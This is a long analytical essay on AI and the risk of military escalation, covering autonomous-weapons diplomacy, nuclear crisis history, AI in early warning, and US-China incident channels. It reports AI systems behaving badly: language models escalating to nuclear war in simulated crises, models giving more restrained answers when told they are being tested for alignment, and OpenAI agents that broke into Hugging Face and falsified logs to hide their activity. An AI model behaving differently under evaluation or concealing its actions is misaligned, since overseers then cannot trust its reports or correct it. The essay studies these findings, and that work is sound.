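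A majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by about 2 a.m. on Saturday, during the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

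Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same result. Accounts of the American role differ more. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegation looked for a compromise. The United States had reason to be satisfied with the wording, since it had never wanted a binding treaty. American officials told delegates that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

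The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Washington had wanted five years. Whether the instrument will be binding is as unsettled as it was in 2023. Any one member can still block a binding treaty, but the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one was still possible and called the outcome a "significant achievement".

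Whether a rule is legally binding may matter less than campaigners and diplomats assume. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether restraint lasts, because armies hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. That fear is a weak restraint on the use of autonomous weapons, since neither side can be sure who broke the rule first.

### A treaty without the major military powers

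States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch points out that such treaties can take as little as 15 months to negotiate, because no single state has a veto. None of the seven countries that asked for negotiations in Geneva is a leading producer of autonomous weapons. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

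The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by CNAS, doubts that a ban can be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. The landmine treaty offers evidence for and against her view. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines and almost ended the legal trade. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

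A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect on countries that don't join than the ban on landmines has had. Landmines injure people for decades after a war, and journalists can photograph the victims, so governments that use them damage their reputations. A person killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one killed by a remotely piloted drone. Still, countries that stay out of a treaty sometimes join later, as France and China did in 1984, nine years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

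Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that supporters are increasingly willing to leave the CCW. He expects their decision to depend on what the expert group produces in 2027 and 2028. Waiting keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but it gives armies two more years to become dependent on the weapons.

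## Whether faster weapons and AI advice leave time to de-escalate

Diplomats can discuss autonomous weapons for two more years, but leaders in a crisis may have only days or even minutes to decide. The premise that waiting is worse than acting now is most persuasive in a crisis, because a government that waits too long might lose the forces it needs to respond.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

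In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Suppose a state would lose 100 in a war if its rival struck first, 80 if the state struck first, and nothing if peace held. If the rival will attack with probability *p*, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first is rational only when an attack is more than 80% likely. If new weapons could destroy most of the rival's missiles on the ground, the loss from striking first might fall to 30 and the threshold to 30%. The threshold also falls when a state's own forces become more vulnerable. If the state would lose 200 by being struck first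 and still 80 by striking first, the threshold would be 40%.

Fear can also build on itself. Suppose each government knows how much it would lose by striking first but thinks its rival's loss could be anything from 0 to 100, and both believe there is a 10% chance that the other will attack regardless. A government whose loss is below 10 would strike out of fear, which raises the chance of an attack to 19%. Any government whose loss is below 19 would then strike too, which raises the chance to 27%, and so on until war is certain. If the losses lie between 50 and 150 instead, no government strikes out of fear and the chance stays at 10%.

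Few leaders would reason through so many steps, and even 30% is a high probability to assign to a nuclear attack. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but leaders who have time can lower it by sending a message or making a concession.

### Escalation that nobody intends

Escalation is deliberate when a government intensifies a conflict because it expects to gain. It is inadvertent when a government takes a step intentionally but does not realise how serious it will seem to its rival. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or malfunction. The German bombing of central London in August 1940 was accidental, while Britain's bombing of Berlin in response was deliberate.

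The US Navy may have inadvertently come close to provoking the use of a nuclear weapon on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ, but in the most dramatic one, the captain could not reach Moscow and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

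Putting forces on high alert may deter a deliberate attack, but it leaves less time to catch a mistake.

### How much a single alarm should count

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack on any occasion is 1 in 100,000, then ten million occasions would include about 100 attacks. The system would detect about 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

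In a crisis, leaders may have good reason to think an attack is much more likely, even before any alarm sounds. The table shows how this affects the chance that an alarm is real, and how that chance changes if a second system of the same quality then detects nothing.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After the second system detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
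| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

In the second row, a single alarm pushes a leader's estimate past even the 80% threshold, and waiting a few minutes for the other system brings it back down to 9%. Waiting helps only if the two systems fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty data, the second adds no new information.

### How Kennedy and Khrushchev gained time

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Waiting was risky because the missiles would soon be ready to fire, but Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. He chose a naval blockade, which could stop further weapons from arriving without killing anyone and left Khrushchev to make the next move. Soviet ships carrying weapons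 turned back.

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would bomb the missile site after such an attack, but Kennedy put off the reprisal. He had also insisted that the crews of American Jupiter missiles in Turkey receive new orders not to fire without his permission, even if the Soviet Union attacked them.

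That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters within a few months if the Soviet missiles left Cuba and Moscow kept the deal secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. Secrecy let Kennedy make a concession without seeming to abandon Turkey, an ally.

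Some historians think Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw before he heard of the private offer, because he feared an American invasion. If so, military pressure mattered at least as much as the trade. But the delay also protected Kennedy from acting on incomplete information. American planners did not know that the Soviet Union had dozens of shorter-range nuclear warheads in Cuba, which troops landing on the island might have faced.

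### The alarms of 1983

Soviet officers had far less time on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the error.

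Petrov could not have launched anything himself. The Russian government later said that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems, including radars. But a report of a real attack would have reached leaders who were unusually ready to believe it. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack by the West. Its officers abroad reported details such as lights on late in government offices, and some later said they had not believed their own reports. Headquarters still treated the reports as evidence, and it also ran a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength.

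In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising NATO's alert in response.

How close this came to war is still disputed. In a 1984 assessment, the CIA judged that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack, but in a 1990 review, the president's intelligence advisory board thought the danger might have been grave. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern Bloc records, argues that Soviet intelligence understood it was only an exercise. The evidence that the aircraft went on alert is good, but there is much less evidence of what the leaders in Moscow believed.

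### Faster missiles and automated decisions

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine might take ten. In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, Bugos (2023) warns that newer weapons may give leaders less time to decide and more information than they can absorb.

Her examples include hypersonic gliders, which fly lower than ballistic missiles. A radar near the target can see a ballistic warhead at a height of 1,200 kilometres from about 3,600 kilometres away, but the curve of the Earth hides a glider at 50 kilometres until it is about 800 kilometres away. If both travelled at six kilometres a second, the radar would give about ten minutes' warning of the warhead and about two of the glider. Satellites could still detect both launches, but leaders would wait longer for the radar to confirm or contradict the alarm.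 Hypersonic missiles have made less difference in ordinary combat. Bugos quotes General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, who said in 2022 that Russia's hypersonic missiles had not had game-changing effects in Ukraine.

Armed forces hope that AI will help them keep up with faster weapons. In early warning, it could combine data from many sensors and filter out false alarms. But no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train such a system on tests and simulations. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, American nuclear command depends on more than 250 systems with varying levels of automation. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher cited in the essay,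 points out that promises to keep people in control often leave unclear whether they cover the assessment of warnings. A president could personally make every launch decision and still rely on an AI warning that missiles were coming.

The US military first used AI to select targets on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In late February, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen this strike's target, a Revolutionary Guard complex, in advance. The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI chooses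 targets badly. But faster selection can leave less time to check each target. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day can spend 12 minutes on each target if they check 1,000 a day, but less than two and a half minutes if they check 5,000.

A few governments have considered automating the launch itself. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that can pass authority to launch down to lower levels if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. According to the Modern War Institute, some American analysts want the United States to have an AI-enabled version of Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. Such a system could in principle give leaders more time to decide, because if they were sure of retaliation after their own deaths, they would have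 less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it might act on a false alarm that people would have questioned. The United States and China have pledged to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

### AI models in simulated crises

Leaders could also ask AI for advice. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders.

In one of the first such studies, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day simulation, choosing among 27 actions in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and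 American national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

The models in both studies are now long out of date. Payne tested newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe by accident, and only the player responsible knew it was an accident.

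At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, 125 marks the start of nuclear threats, 450 the use of tactical weapons and 1,000 full nuclear war. The model's highest action in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Three games with deadlines reached full nuclear war. Gemini chose full nuclear war in one of them, and in the other two an accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2 to that level.

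Payne's rules probably explain some of this aggression. The player who chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but the rules set no separate penalty for destroying cities. A model could therefore have escalated because it understood how to win. But the rules did not make escalation inevitable. In one scenario without a deadline, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

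In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. The 32 versions of the question varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was about 21. When he added a sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and all 20 models became less willing.

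Without the added sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. A model that seems restrained during a safety test may give more aggressive advice to an officer who does not mention a test, though Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving him.

The two studies are hard to compare, because Chupilkin asked a single question and Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns. Few studies so far compare models with people, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave models the same briefings and options as participants in human training exercises. None of these studies can show how a deployed system would behave. In each, the model's answer is the decision, but a military system would more likely give staff a summary or a list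 of options, using secret data and instructions that outside researchers have never seen. The studies are better evidence that deadlines and small changes in wording can alter a model's advice.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI has already misled officers outside a simulation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military made plans to intercept the ship.

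The news agency Report (2026) adds from CNN's account that two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with AI. A chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

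This account rests on anonymous sources, and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war. In *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. But CNN's sources said different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for checking their output. One of them said such errors were not isolated, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools too easily.

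American intelligence had made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. In 2026, too, a ship moved far more slowly than a missile, and officials had time to check the report before the planned boarding. The AI tools made the mistake harder to notice because they presented a guess in the same form as a verified finding.

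### Whether technology could add time

AI could also help leaders de-escalate by giving them better information. Bugos mentions the view that improved surveillance could stabilise a confrontation, and the Modern War Institute cites analysts who think AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning. If AI made the false alarms in the earlier example a tenth as common, an alarm on an ordinary day would have about a 50% chance of being a real attack, instead of 9%. A more reliable system therefore gives leaders fewer false alarms but a stronger reason to act on any alarm they receive.

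If AI cut the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to four, a president would have six more minutes to think. But officials promote military AI mainly as a way to act faster than an enemy, according to Știrile ProTV. A commander who uses the saved time to strike sooner pressures the other side to do the same.

Leaders whose weapons can survive an attack have more time, because they can wait to see whether an alarm is real. AI might make submarines easier to attack by detecting the faint wakes and temperature changes they leave in the sea. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help hide submarines too, for instance by controlling underwater drones that imitate them. It suggests that a decisive lead in finding or hiding submarines might not last long and would be hard to recognise. Uncertainty about which submarines were real could discourage a first strike, but it could also encourage both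 sides to build more weapons.

Governments can also slow their own forces, for example by storing warheads away from missiles or taking bombers off alert, as President George H. W. Bush did in 1991. Critics object that in a crisis both sides would rush to ready their weapons, and each might mistake the other's preparations for an attack. The danger is smaller when a country slows only its vulnerable weapons, such as missiles in silos, and keeps submarines at sea. A rival that readied its silo missiles first would still face retaliation from the submarines, so neither side would need to hurry.

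## Hotlines, incident agreements and the US-China channel on AI

A frightened government may refuse to take its weapons off alert because doing so gives up some readiness. Hotlines, rules for encounters at sea and other confidence-building measures require much less, since they leave every weapon in place and let both sides' forces keep operating while their leaders explain themselves. Where these measures work, a government can both talk and act, whereas the premise about the harm of waiting depends on its having to choose between them.

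### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Washington proposed a direct link in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the link opened that August (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side typed in its own language. Translators could therefore work from an exact text, and leaders had time to think before they answered.

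The hotline's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Washington and Moscow, which supported opposite sides, exchanged 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, in case Soviet ships nearby mistook the flight for an attack on Egypt. The State Department text in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* cites American fleet movements in that war as evidence of the hotline's value.

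Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. He wrote that such action "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria in response. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

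The superpowers used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. But Leonid Brezhnev sent his most alarming message of the war through his ambassador in Washington, warning that he might act alone in the Middle East. Nixon's advisers answered with a worldwide military alert.

Leaders have also ignored the hotline or used it to apply pressure. Nobody used it in the tense weeks before the 1967 war, and Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message on it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. This is hard to settle because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, neither government has released an official list of the times they used the hotline.

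The 1967 messages suggest that a hotline helps most when a leader uses it to explain something the other side can see. Soviet crews could watch where the American aircraft went, but the Soviets could not check Johnson's assurances that he was restraining Israel, and Kosygin complained that events in Syria did not match them.

Washington and Moscow added satellite circuits to their hotline in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008. They have done less to ensure that it would survive an attack. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear exchange, so leaders could lose it when they needed it to end a war.

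### Rules for ships and aircraft

A hotline helps leaders after something has gone wrong, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave ships' captains and pilots rules to prevent incidents. During the 1960s American and Soviet ships had bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft had flown mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes near an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew.

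According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires ships that follow the other navy to keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. A protocol added in 1973 also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in the two capitals, and their delegations meet every year to review the agreement. Officers can therefore settle a complaint about a reckless captain without turning it into a diplomatic dispute.

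Two years after the US-Soviet incidents at sea agreement took effect, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident.

The agreement may not fully explain the early fall in incidents. The two governments signed it in the same week as SALT I, when both wanted better relations and might have restrained their captains without it. New international rules for preventing collisions overlapped with the agreement, but they took effect only in 1977, too late to explain the early fall. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that ships and aircraft no longer need to come close to watch each other, which may explain fewer encounters in recent decades but not in 1974.

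Better evidence that the agreement reduced incidents comes from the 1980s. Relations had become hostile again, yet Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. If good relations alone had caused the decline, incidents should have increased again when relations worsened. American and Russian naval delegations still held their annual meeting in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

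The agreement could not prevent incidents that a government wanted. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, because Moscow claimed the waters and the United States was sailing through to dispute the claim.

### The risk reduction centres of 1987

The hotline was for presidents and general secretaries, who didn't need to contact each other about routine missile tests. In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, where staff exchanged standard messages at any hour, including advance notice of missile launches. The Centers later also handled the inspection notices and lists of weapons that the INF and START treaties required.

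A notice of this kind gives early-warning officers a harmless explanation when they see a missile rise at the announced time and place. It takes almost no effort to send, and the officers can check it against the radar.

Governments have since used these links for newer dangers. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the centres took on cyber incidents in 2013, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. The warning showed Moscow that Washington knew about the interference, but it came after Russian hackers had stolen and released Democratic Party emails.

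### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the crew for eleven days. In 1998 the two countries had set up a link between their presidents and signed an agreement to consult on safety at sea. American officials still spent hours telephoning Chinese officials who did not respond.

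Much the same happened in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused. It later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese officials may have stayed silent in 2001 because they did not yet know what had happened or what their leaders wanted them to say. In 2023 they refused openly, which made the refusal a protest. China has also suspended regular military talks to punish the United States for supporting Taiwan. A government that treats talks as a favour to the other side is most likely to withhold them when relations are worst.

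Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, argued that an incidents agreement with China would fail for a different reason. The Soviet navy sailed the world's oceans and wanted the same freedom of movement as the American navy, whereas China objects to American surveillance near its coast however the crews behave. China also often used civilian vessels, which the 1972 rules would not cover. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and then stopped in front of it. His legal objection has held up better than his claim that the Chinese navy was too weak to treat as an equal. The two countries agreed on voluntary rules for encounters in 2014, but Chinese and American crews have continued to accuse each other of dangerous manoeuvres.

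In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the US and Chinese militaries would set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate". Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* notes that such channels had existed for years but had sometimes fallen out of use.

Russia has also withdrawn from exchanges of information. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures that grew out of the 1975 Helsinki conference, European and North American states are supposed to share data about their forces and explain unusual troop movements. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the army on its border, and Russia did not reply. Russia stopped sharing its data in 2023. The measures did not prevent the invasion, though War on the Rocks argues that a break with agreed behaviour can serve as a warning, and Russia's silence in 2022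 was one. A false alarm about a missile launch could be as dangerous to Russia as to the United States, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Keaten and Chan reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI while Beijing protested against "restrictions and pressure". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials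 naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so both countries can still use AI to detect an attack, assess the warning and recommend a response. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither government offered a way to verify the pledge.

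The talks then lapsed because the new Trump administration showed little interest. They resumed in May 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that he did not think they would be talking if China were ahead. His view may explain why the United States is willing to talk, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that the guardrails will preserve the American lead.

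At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

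Chinese officials presented the dialogue as part of a wider effort to govern AI globally. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

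Bessent described narrower aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said they had started the dialogue and were still establishing a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Six days after the speech, Washington tightened its chip controls.

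Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September summit** | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", and a channel for incidents | Continued dialogue on AI, joint action against misuse, and AI under human control |
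| **November meeting** | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Closer coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The Chinese report of the November meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (China Military, 2026), does not mention military decisions. Xi's general phrase about human control could include them, but it could equally refer to companies losing control of their models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from either government contains the military pledge.

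Bessent's own wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement would require a person to take part when a drone chooses a target, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every target to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, interviewed by VOA, warns that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

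Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What an incident channel needs

The Soviet and American navies could report collisions because their own crews were on the ships. Private companies run most advanced AI, and a government cannot report an accident that a company has not told it about. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed by VOA, therefore thinks both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Companies would have to report quickly, because a foreign government that discovered an intruder would want an explanation much sooner than a law California passed in 2025 required. That law gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents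 to the state, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other of incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests a lower threshold, with notification whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but the first might arrive after patients had been hurt. Under Triolo's, officials might have to sort through many trivial intrusions, but they could explain a dangerous one before it did damage.

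Both sides would also need technical staff who could read an agent's records and answer questions about them, and a rule for passing the most serious cases upwards. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

Triolo thinks the channel's survival in bad times would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A full report of an intrusion would explain how the agent got in, and the recipient could use the same method against someone else. A question can also reveal secrets. In the spring, American officers believed a false AI-generated report about a Chinese ship's cargo. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but if the report had been true, the question would have warned the crew.

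### An AI agent in a foreign network

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered the network of a Chinese electricity company, the company's engineers would see an intruder using American servers and hiding its activity. They would see the same thing if an American intelligence agency were preparing to cut off the power.

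The first difficulty would be speed. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says that the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. If a similar intrusion hit China's power grid, a week would be a long time for Chinese officials to be unsure who was responsible.

Once the company knew, it would stop the agent, preserve its records and tell the American government. Technical staff would confirm that the case met the threshold and send Beijing a notice with the times of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the machines it reached. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records. The notice could omit details of the agent's method if it gave the engineers enough information to find and remove whatever the agent had left behind.

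The details matter because a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 40% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect Washington to send an explanation after 90% of real accidents and a false one after 60% of deliberate attacks. A bare claim of an accident should lower their estimate only to about 31%. If they think an attacker would reveal a full and accurate list of machines only 10% of the time, a notice with that list should lower their estimate to about 7%.

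Silence would also affect their judgement, and under the assumptions used for a bare statement, it should raise the estimate to about 73%. Without a channel, silence might mean only that nobody knew whom to call, but once a channel exists, a company that is slow to report an accident to its government can make it look like an attack. It may therefore be dangerous to open a channel before domestic reporting rules are in place.

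The case would be harder if the agent ran on a Chinese model that anyone could download, because Beijing might not know who was using it and Washington might not believe that Beijing didn't know.

### Whether talks replace limits

One objection to these measures is that they let governments look responsible while they continue to race. The dialogue puts no limit on either country's AI, and War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. If so, the talks could go on for years without producing a limit, while officials cite them as proof that they are dealing with the danger.

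Supporters reply that such measures have often come before limits. The hotline agreement of June 1963 preceded the Limited Test Ban Treaty by less than two months. In September 1971, eight months before SALT I, the superpowers agreed to modernise the hotline and to report nuclear accidents. They agreed on the risk reduction centres three months before they signed the INF Treaty.

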